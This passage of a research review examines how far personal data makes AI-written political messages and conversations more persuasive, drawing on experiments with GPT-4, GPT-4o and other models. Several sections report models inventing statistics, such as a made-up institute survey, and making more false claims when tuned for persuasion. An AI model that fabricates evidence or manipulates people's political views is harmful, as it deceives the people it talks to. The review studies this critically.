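| Debate, profile | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34.0% |
| Debate, invented statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 43.5% |
| Debate, profile and invented statistics | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51.0% |
| Static argument by a human | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32.1% |
| Static argument by the AI | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 45.9% |

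The profile alone did worse than the simple prompt on both measures. The margins of error are so wide that this could easily be chance, and none of the differences between debate types was statistically significant. Still, the direction is the opposite of what the debate study found.

Timm and colleagues noticed that the personalized replies spent much of their length empathizing and restating the person's opinion, which left less room for facts. GPT-4 had little opportunity to do this in the earlier study, where it had only two sentences and was instructed not to address its opponent directly unless they did so first. The simple prompt was also a demanding comparison, because the AI received the person's starting rating and a short statement of their opinion in every debate. The profile added only demographics and personality, which were less directly relevant.

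Combining the profile with invented statistics had the best result in the table. In one debate about content moderation, the first copy of the model described its opponent as a teacher with a master's degree who might worry about censorship and critical thinking. The second invented a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62% of social media users said that moderation leads to healthier discussion. The final reply presented moderation as a way to let everyone be heard and cited the 62% figure.

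If the AI invents such a figure, this is manipulation because it deceives someone, and the profile helps the AI choose which falsehood to tell. It is unclear whether the profile made the deception more effective, because the combined version also had three copies of the model planning each reply together. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that this planning may account for the combined version's success. They didn't test a version in which the same three copies planned their replies and invented statistics without knowing anything about the teacher.

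## Demographic facts in written political messages

Much political persuasion reaches people as text they can't answer, such as an email, a leaflet or a social media post. Two research teams have tested whether GPT-4 writes more persuasive texts of this kind when it has demographic facts about the reader, and neither found a gain. Both compared personalized messages directly with generic ones, and both had far more people in each condition than the live debates did.

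### Correct, wrong and missing profiles

In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, 8,587 Americans first reported up to ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, religion, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Software then assigned each person one of four political issues and one of four conditions. About 10% read nothing, as a control group, and 16% read a generic message. Another 64% read a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes. For the remaining 10%, GPT-4 tailored the message to attributes they didn't have. Each message was about 200 words long, and everyone answered five questions about their assigned issue.

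The instructions differed less between conditions than in the debate study. In every condition, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. In the two targeted conditions, they also gave it the attributes and told it to use them without mentioning them.

The table gives each condition's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

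| Issue | Generic message | Correct profile | Mismatched profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance (*P* = 0.226). That *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. The result is hard to reconcile with a 2-point gain from these profiles, but it doesn't rule out a half-point gain.

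The results also differed by issue. On China and NATO, the generic message was more persuasive by a statistically significant margin. On digital privacy, where GPT-4 argued against stronger privacy rights, the tailored messages were slightly more persuasive than the generic one, but messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did just as well, so knowledge of the reader can't explain the difference. Renewable energy is nearly useless as a test because so many participants already supported it that no message changed their views.

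On NATO, messages written with the reader's correct profile did 4.7 points better than those written with a mismatched profile, but worse than those written with no profile.

Across all four issues, messages written for a mismatched profile had half the effect of generic ones (*P* = 0.016), a loss of 3.1 points. Using the correct profile recovered 1.7 of those points, but this recovery isn't statistically reliable. Perhaps fitting a message to an attribute makes GPT-4 leave out its best general argument, and choosing the right attribute makes up for only part of the loss.

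Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't clearly make its messages more persuasive. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (*P* = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one (*P* = 0.805). No single attribute, including party, stood out as especially useful. Hackenburg and Margetts also tested whether microtargeting worked better on some groups of readers. They found no difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. People aged 46 or older responded more to the targeted messages than younger people did, but this was the only difference in six comparisons and may well be due to chance.

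### How well GPT-4 knew the groups

Hackenburg and Margetts question how well models know demographic groups, citing an evaluation of nine language models, six of them from OpenAI, across 22 US demographic groups. None of the models reproduced the groups' spread of political opinions, and asking a model to play a member of a group barely helped.

GPT-4 may have predicted a group's beliefs incorrectly, or it may have predicted the group's most common opinion correctly but written as if every member held it. Hackenburg and Margetts cite evidence that training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, as companies do, can reduce the many opinions found among Democrats, for example, to a single typical one.

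Hackenburg and Margetts didn't measure how accurate GPT-4's picture was of the groups it wrote for. Their results therefore can't show whether its messages relied on wrong assumptions about readers or on correct ones that made them no more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest checking whether models are best at persuading the groups whose opinions they represent best.

The closest thing to a check on whether readers noticed the tailoring is a question about who would find each message persuasive. People who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say it would work best on someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. People who read a message tailored to the wrong profile were 2.8 points more likely than those who read a correctly tailored one to choose someone "very different". So the tailoring was barely noticeable.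 Most people thought every kind of message would persuade people both like and unlike themselves.

### Tailoring against conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to test two textbook ideas: that people respond better to a message adapted to them, and that they change their minds more when they think actively about an argument. Psychologists call this active thinking elaboration, and a conversation might encourage it.

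They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and the other with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. The samples roughly matched the US census on age, gender and race, and had similar numbers of Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4 argued against the person's existing view, or for an assigned side if the person was neutral. Its profile of the reader included much the same information as Hackenburg and Margetts's, plus income and marital status.

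| Treatment | Did GPT-4 have the profile? | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | No | Wrote one message with strong arguments |
| Microtargeted message | Yes | Wrote one message for this reader |
| Direct persuasion | Yes | Argued its case in a six-turn conversation |
| Motivational interview | Yes | Asked questions over six turns to draw out the person's own reasons for changing |

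Contrary to Argyle and colleagues' prediction, the treatments did not become more persuasive in the order of the table. Compared with a control group that read or chatted about board games, people moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no treatment clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

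Each treatment had a little over 300 people per experiment, which the researchers calculated was enough to detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. That is half of a 3-point effect, so a 20% or 30% improvement from targeting could have gone unnoticed. Tappin and colleagues' most successful targeting made video ads about 70% more effective, and an improvement that large would probably have shown up here.

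Argyle and colleagues also examined what GPT-4 had written. They had another model summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, then used software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The full texts formed separate clusters for each treatment, but the summarized arguments largely overlapped. For the researchers this was good news, since it meant they were comparing styles of persuasion without also varying the quality of the arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 used the profile to adjust its presentation and then made much the same case to everyone. If the value of knowing someone lies in picking a different argument, the experiment may hardly have tested it. (A one-sentence summary could also miss a well-chosen example, so the overlap doesn't prove that the arguments were identical.)

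Both kinds of conversation included the profile, so the study can compare a personalized conversation with a personalized message, but it can't show whether a profile is more useful in a conversation than in a message. Hackenburg, who wrote *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024) with Margetts, said in an interview that it might be, because a longer exchange could give the model more room to use the information it has.

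### The dispute over "when" and "if"

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion, warned in a 2024 letter, *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*, against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's result as conclusive evidence that AI can't make personalization work. Hackenburg and Margetts replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. They had described their finding as a likely lower bound on what language models could do, and concluded only that microtargeting with current models is not "guaranteed" to help. The two pairs still disagree about why microtargeting didn't help.

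Teeny and Matz said a null result was to be expected because the experiment used ten "simple sociodemographics" rather than the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, summarize the reasoning as being that personalizing a message on a trait shouldn't help if the trait has no psychological importance to the person. For example, a 58-year-old Methodist woman may not care what other 58-year-old Methodists think about NATO. Teeny has kept to this view. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about his work with Matz, says demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. Its example is advertising a fantasy film to science-fiction fans, some of whom can't stand dragons and elves.

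Hackenburg and Margetts called the objection "puzzling" because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes and votes. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because groups with different attitudes can still respond similarly to a message. Democrats and Republicans disagree about a great deal, yet the ads in experiments by Coppock and colleagues moved both groups by similarly small amounts.

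Hackenburg also said in the interview that richer data seemed unlikely to help if basic facts didn't, though he wanted more research on this. But in the flu-shot experiments, more relevant facts seem to have made targeting more effective, which is a reason to doubt his guess.

Their other complaint was that GPT-4 hadn't personalized its messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted this, and the small differences in perceived similarity support it. But messages targeted using the wrong attributes did half as well as generic ones. The two should have done about equally well if GPT-4 had barely changed its messages, so its changes evidently affected persuasion, even if readers hardly noticed them.

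GPT-4's generic message may also have been hard to improve with a profile because it already used the argument that works best on nearly everyone. That would still count against personalization, since a campaign that can get a strong generic message for free has no reason to pay for data. It also wouldn't explain why tailoring made the messages about China and NATO worse.

### What could settle it

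The objection about thin data is the easiest to test. Researchers could give the same model demographic facts about some readers and personality scores for others, and compare both with the same generic message on the same issues. If the personality scores didn't help either, the objection would fail. Comparing existing studies is a poor substitute because, as Jones and Bergen note, the studies that found benefits from psychological data differ from the demographic ones in many other ways. They call it premature to credit the psychological data for those benefits. For example, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had people rate how persuasive messages were, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes after the message.

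Researchers can also test the idea about psychological weight if they first ask people how much each attribute matters to them, then predict who will respond to tailoring. If they decide only after tailoring fails that the readers must not have cared about their age or party, the idea can fit any result.

Weak tailoring carries the same risk. An experimenter could show people two messages, ask which was written for them, and decide beforehand how often they must choose correctly for the tailoring to count as adequate. Without a check like this, a critic can always say that the model should have tailored more, and the only acceptable proof of good tailoring would be that it persuaded people.

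The slogan "when, not if" can't be refuted in its general form, because no number of failed experiments could show that personalization never works with any data, on any topic, for anyone. Teeny and Matz's *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) has since proposed a framework that classifies studies by the source and type of their data, the complexity of the personalization and how the message reaches people. This could help researchers plan systematic tests, but it also supplies many untried combinations to point to after each null result. Argyle and colleagues ask anyone who finds a kind of customization that works to explain why it succeeds where the usual kind fails.

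Noels and colleagues suggest that it is more useful to ask which approach works best, and by how much, than whether personalization can help, because a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without. But GPT-4 had instructions to use the profile and evidently didn't fall back on the generic message when that would have worked better, so it is still worth asking whether personalization helps actual models.

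### After GPT-4

Both experiments used GPT-4, in 2023 and 2024, and current models are much more capable. There is little later evidence on written messages, but it hasn't reversed the result. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, showed American parents two possible climate futures. Each parent read about them in a factual report, in AI-written letters from an unnamed person in 2050, or in letters from their own future child, which the AI wrote using the child's name, age, gender and location. The child's letters did no better than the unnamed person's at raising support for climate policies (*P* = 0.68) or donations (*P* = 0.82).

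This test is weaker than it looks, partly because the stranger's letters had no detectable effect compared with the report, so personalization had little to amplify. The main analysis also included only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios (659 who saw the report, 515 who saw the stranger's letters and 480 who saw the child's), and different sorts of people may have dropped out of each group.

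Yazan and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and found that a neutral-sounding assistant was less persuasive when it fitted its explanations to people's work and hobbies. However, they tested this in a conversation about a fictional flood barrier, not in a political message. The large British study of political conversations, which included newer models than GPT-4, found a very small gain from personal data.

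None of these written tests measures one possible benefit of personalization, which is that it may get people to read a message at all. The researchers paid participants and put the messages in front of them, whereas real political messages have to compete for attention. As Margetts remarked in the interview, "in general, people prefer shopping to politics." Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show how much this can matter in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave people a chatbot that argued about universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, and the average effect was about a tenth as large as that of a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade people. The experiment didn't vary what the chatbot knew about its users,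 so it didn't test personalization. But if a personal detail makes someone open an email they would otherwise have deleted, a profile could be useful even if the email is no more persuasive than a generic one.

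## Personal data in large-scale political conversations

The most precise estimate of how much personal data adds to an AI's political persuasion is 0.43 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), a far larger project than any of the experiments above. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with British adults. The three studies involved 42,357 different people, but the paper counts 76,977 participants because many took part more than once.

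Each participant first answered three questions about a policy, such as building homes on low-quality green belt land, and wrote down the reasons for their view. They then talked for two to ten turns with an AI that argued for the policy, and answered the same questions again. A control group chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The AI received personal information in a random half of the persuasive conversations.

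### Three ways to use the data

In Study 1, the researchers put each person's starting score and written reasons in the AI's prompt and instructed it to use them to tailor its replies. If a commuter had written about the missing bus, the AI had his main objection before the conversation began. The generic version had neither the data nor the instruction, so the comparison measures their combined effect. Earlier dialogues about conspiracy beliefs used much the same method.

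Study 2 added fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. The researchers took the conversations from Study 1, dropped those from the weakest models, and used each person's starting attitude, issue and demographics to predict their final attitude. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond that prediction. They then trained a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, to imitate the AI's side of those conversations. About half of the examples included personal information, so the models could learn how a successful persuader had used it.

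The third method, in Studies 2 and 3, used a reward model, a second AI that scores the first one's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would have changed their mind by the end. At every turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. With personal data, the reward model could pick the reply it predicted would change that person's mind the most. The profile now included age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, as well as how confident people were in their view and how much the issue mattered to them.

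The reward model had learned from the results of thousands of conversations, which an AI with only a profile lacks. But the same model wrote all the candidate replies at each turn, following the same strategy, which limited how much they could differ. If the AI had written 12 versions of an argument about exhaust fumes, the reward model couldn't select one about the missing bus.

### A gain of less than half a point

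Across all methods and studies, personal data made the conversations 0.43 points more persuasive, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so the data made the AI about 5% more effective. The table shows the separate estimates. The researchers trained the "open" models for conversation themselves and used the "developer" models as the companies had trained them.

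| Study | Models | Method | Gain from personal data (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | Prompt | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Developer | Prompt | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | Prompt | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open | Prompt | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
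| 2 | Open | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning and reward model | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developer | Prompt | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developer | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer | Prompt | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

No estimate reaches 1 point, although several of the intervals do. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were 0.43 points in every row. The four rows with a reward model average 0.67 points and the other seven average 0.36, but that difference could easily be chance too.

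The small gain is surprising because the AI was given more than the "simple sociodemographics" that Teeny and Matz had criticized. It was also given people's own reasons for their views, which should be among the most useful things for a persuader to know. Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways, though clumsy tailoring could also explain it. The profiles didn't include personality scores, so the study provides no direct evidence about them.

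The researchers point out that small effects can still matter when a campaign reaches many people. Adding personal data to the prompt raises the effect from 8.5 points to about 8.9. This costs almost nothing if the campaign already has the data, but other campaigns would have to buy or collect it.

### Why smaller experiments can't settle the matter

Suppose an experiment compares personalized conversations with generic ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many people in each group:

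$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's final answers. The 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, in standard errors, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of passing it. With an assumed σ of 25 points and a δ of 0.43:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 625}{0.185} \approx 53{,}000$$

That's 106,000 people in total. Researchers can reduce this number by measuring attitudes before the conversation, since final answers differ mostly because people disagreed to begin with. If starting and final answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the starting answers shrinks the standard deviation from σ to σ√(1 − *r*²). The standard errors reported by Hackenburg and colleagues imply an adjusted standard deviation of about 16 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 if the unadjusted standard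 deviation is 25. The experiment then needs about 22,000 people per group. The comparisons in the table above add up to about 46,000 conversations per group, which is why the pooled estimate is so precise.

With the same adjusted standard deviation, smaller experiments can reliably detect only much larger gains:

| People per group | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection (points) |
|---|---|
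| 150 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 |
| 22,000 | 0.43 |

An experiment with 500 people per group would detect a true gain of 0.43 points from personalization only about 7% of the time. To be statistically significant, its estimate would have to reach about 2 points, more than four times the true gain. About one in eight significant results from such experiments would wrongly suggest that personalization reduces persuasion.

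Even if the true gain were always about half a point, small studies would produce many null results, a few large gains and an occasional backfire, which is roughly the pattern in the published literature. Some of the differences between their results may still be real, because the studies used different data, topics and outcomes. Small studies can also rule out the large gains that people often worry about.

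### What made the AI more persuasive

Most of the persuasion required no special technique. A basic prompt, which told the AI only to be as persuasive as it could, moved people by 8.34 points. The researchers also measured how much various changes to the AI added:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
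| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, developer models | 0.63 |
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

Training a model with ten times the computing power is very expensive, while adding personal data takes only one paragraph in a prompt. Personal data wasn't the only method with a small effect, since the reward model also added little to the developers' models. But the prompt about facts and evidence, which anyone can copy, added five times as much as personal data did.

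Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful changes worked largely by adding more factual claims to the conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims. In Study 3, the information prompt produced about 22 per conversation, compared with 4 for the basic prompt. Comparing prompts across all three studies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, a full profile of the person adds as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

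The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but the prompts changed more than the number of claims, so the results don't prove that the claims made the AI more persuasive. In Study 3, a prompt instructing the AI to emphasize what other people believe produced 12 claims per conversation but was slightly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

A later study casts more doubt on the explanation. Facts may persuade people, but telling a model to use more of them doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The prompt made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with a plain prompt, but by only 11 with the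 information prompt. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment. Conversations with more sources and numbers weren't associated with larger changes of opinion either.

Making the AI more persuasive often made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate. The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and use of personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

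The false claims seem to have been a side effect. When the researchers told the large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would help, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, a false statistic can mislead a person even if the AI knows nothing about them.

### Champion debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on speed and volume comes from contests between AI and skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, and in a separate experiment it raised over three times as much for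 Save the Children as the canvassers did.

The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. This cut its effect by 4.2 points, and the AI only tied with debaters who had practiced against it and studied their earlier conversations. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, they can't tell which mattered more.

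Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make the case look strong. Making more claims might also raise the chance that the AI includes one that a particular person finds convincing. If this last explanation is right, a profile of the person should help most when there is room for only one argument, as in the short debates with GPT-4.

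Nobody has tested whether a profile of the user would make newer models more persuasive. The contest with experts and the experiments by Chen and colleagues both included models newer than those in the 2025 study and measured how persuasive they were, but neither varied what personal information the AI had. Chen and colleagues did rate how much each model asked about the user's situation and responded to what the user had said. But a model may ask more questions when a person seems receptive, so those ratings can't show that tailoring changed anyone's mind.

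The AI's lead over humans was also fairly consistent, reaching statistical significance in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. This is only indirect evidence against the value of personalization, because different styles of argument could still work best for different groups.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

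### Does a conversation replace a profile?

In the 2025 study, conversations were more persuasive than static messages of about 200 words. A message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage in their much smaller experiments.

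The advantage of the GPT-4o conversation over the static message may not last. Among people who answered again a month later, the conversation had an effect of 3.2 points and the message 3.0.

A conversation could be more persuasive because the AI learns about the person along the way. If people state their main objection in their first reply, a profile gives the AI a head start of only one message. This would explain both why conversation helped and why personal data added so little.

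However, the prompts that put the most emphasis on learning about the person were less persuasive than the basic prompt. One told the AI to practice deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out someone's views and listens before making a case. It was 1.5 points less persuasive. Another, which told the AI to find out what the person valued and argue in those terms, was 0.8 points less persuasive. In Study 3, both prompts produced only about two factual claims per conversation. Listening may have helped, but not enough to make up for the arguments it displaced. Alternatively, current models may be poor at using what people tell them.

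The human persuaders provide similar, tentative evidence. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

If conversation does replace a profile, personal data should help more in a static message, where the recipient can't reply. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain in static messages, but their experiment used demographic facts, not people's own reasons. The 2025 study could have filled this gap, since it also personalized half of its static messages, but its published estimates of personalization cover only the conversations. The static groups were also too small for a precise estimate. With the 957 people in Study 3's group, the gain could be estimated only to within about 2 points either way.

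A cheaper experiment could test whether conversation works because the AI responds to the individual. Some people would have a normal conversation, while others would read a transcript of someone else's conversation on the same issue. The transcript would contain as many words and claims, but the AI would have aimed them at a different person. If readers changed their views as much as the people who took part, learning about the individual can't be what makes conversation persuasive. If they changed their views less, the result would be harder to interpret, because readers also don't get to argue back. Detecting a 3-point drop in persuasion would take only about 450 people per group, by the formula above.

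## Personality and values

Neither the demographic experiments nor the large British study gave the AI personality scores, the kind of data that Teeny and Matz consider more promising. Their own research matches messages to psychological traits, on the theory that an outgoing person and a shy one respond to different appeals. Most of it uses the Big Five, each of which is a scale on which everyone falls somewhere:

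- Openness is a preference for novelty over convention.
- Conscientiousness is a tendency to be organized and dependable.
- Extraversion is a liking for company, excitement and stimulation.
- Agreeableness is a tendency to be kind and cooperative.
- Neuroticism is a tendency to become anxious or upset.

For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome. The version for extraverts featured nightlife until sunrise and locals to befriend. The version for people low in conscientiousness featured sleeping in and the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" (This is different from giving the AI itself a personality, as Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) did in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*.)

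### Facebook ads before chatbots

Personality targeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and claimed to sway voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say the firm probably exaggerated. They are more confident that targeting works in general, citing a review of 702 experimental tests that found a modest correlation (0.17) between matching a message to its audience and persuasion.

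The best-known field evidence comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), who describe three Facebook campaigns in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers had a database of users who had taken a personality test, so they could pick Likes associated with a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" suggested introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion.

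Two of the campaigns showed each audience both a matching ad and a mismatched one. The first advertised a British beauty retailer to women, and the second advertised a crossword app. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Campaign | Audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | Introverted | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | Extraverted | 14.4 | 11.4 |
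| Crossword app (installs) | Low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app (installs) | High openness | 478 | 537 |

Matching ads for the beauty retailer led to 1.54 times as many purchases per person as mismatched ones, or one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks.

But a retailer with no personality data would send everyone the ad that worked best overall, the one for introverts. If the two audiences were equally large, that would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 from matching the ad to each woman's personality. So knowing the women's personalities increased purchases by about 11%, not 54%, and even that gain depends on a difference among extraverts that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad in both audiences, so the company could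 have shown it to everyone without losing anything.

The third campaign, which promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, did include an untailored ad. These fans were more introverted than average. The game company's usual ad began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored one asked, "Phew! Hard day?" and suggested winding down with a puzzle. The tailored ad raised installs from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. Only this introverted audience saw the two ads, so the calmer one may have been better for everybody, though Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation. They also consider their results conservative, because they judged each person's personality from a single Like.

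### Who saw which ad

All three comparisons have a more basic problem. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience saw which ad. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the platform optimizes the mix of users for each ad, so the people who see one ad may differ from those who see the other. For example, introverts who saw the calm beauty ad might have been keener shoppers than introverts who saw the lively one.

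The crossword campaign shows how uneven ad delivery can be. Among people low in openness, the matching ad reached 18,210 and the mismatched ad reached 8,926. An even random split wouldn't produce that gap, though the gap doesn't prove that the two groups differed in other ways.

Eckles and colleagues raised the problem in a letter to the journal. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her coauthors accepted that Facebook's algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but thought them unlikely to explain these results. They have a point, because software that found keener shoppers for one ad would normally raise that ad's sales in both audiences, but each beauty ad did better with the audience it was designed for. Still, the software could have learned different things about the two audiences, so the pattern doesn't rule out a delivery effect. Sharp and colleagues argued that the findings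 refuted psychological targeting, a claim that Matz and her coauthors rejected in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

Later work has strengthened the objection about delivery. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), platforms' tools for comparing ads don't support causal conclusions the way randomized experiments do. They can still help predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. That may be all an advertiser needs to know, but it doesn't show that people bought because an ad suited their personality.

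### The first tests with language models

Language models made the ads easy to write, and researchers could now assign them at random. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. The prompts were minimal, such as a request for an iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

In the first two studies, GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote one ad for people high in a trait and another for people low in it. Participants saw both and rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale. The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the matching ad, in standard deviations of preference per standard deviation of the trait. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

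| Trait | iPhone (120 people) | iPhone (471 people) | Nike sneakers (192 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36* | 0.16* | 0.19* |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29* | 0.20* | 0.08 |
| Extraversion | 0.40* | 0.29* | 0.19* |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected an ad written for calm people to appeal to anxious people too. In the larger iPhone test, telling some participants that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no detectable difference.

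The researchers also tested values by having ChatGPT write five speeches for climate action, each based on one of five "moral foundations", considerations that people weigh differently when they judge right and wrong. Participants divided 100 points among the speeches by how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness (0.25), authority (0.22) or loyalty (0.17) gave more points to the matching speech, but matching on care and purity had no reliable effect. Matching messages about exercise to whether people focus on achieving gains or avoiding losses also had no reliable effect.

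All these results measure relative preference, so they can't show that a matching ad worked better than an ordinary one or made anyone want an iPhone.

The third study therefore asked people what they would pay. When people saw several iPhone ads, those one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad, after accounting for what they would pay in the other ads. For openness, the difference was $19 and not quite significant. But the phone was the same in every ad, so some participants may have used the price to express how much they liked the ad. The researchers then ran a stricter version in which 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one climate speech. Matching still improved the ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it had no significant effect on what people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

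### The one comparison with a generic ad

Only the fourth study compared personalized ads with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote ads for each person's most pronounced trait. Everyone saw a personalized and a generic ad for the weekend in Rome, and another pair for Nike sneakers. The figures below compare people who saw the personalized ad first with those who saw the generic ad first.

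| Product | Gain in rating (seven-point scale) | Gain in stated willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Rome | 0.43* | $117* |
| Nike sneakers | 0.17 | $5 |

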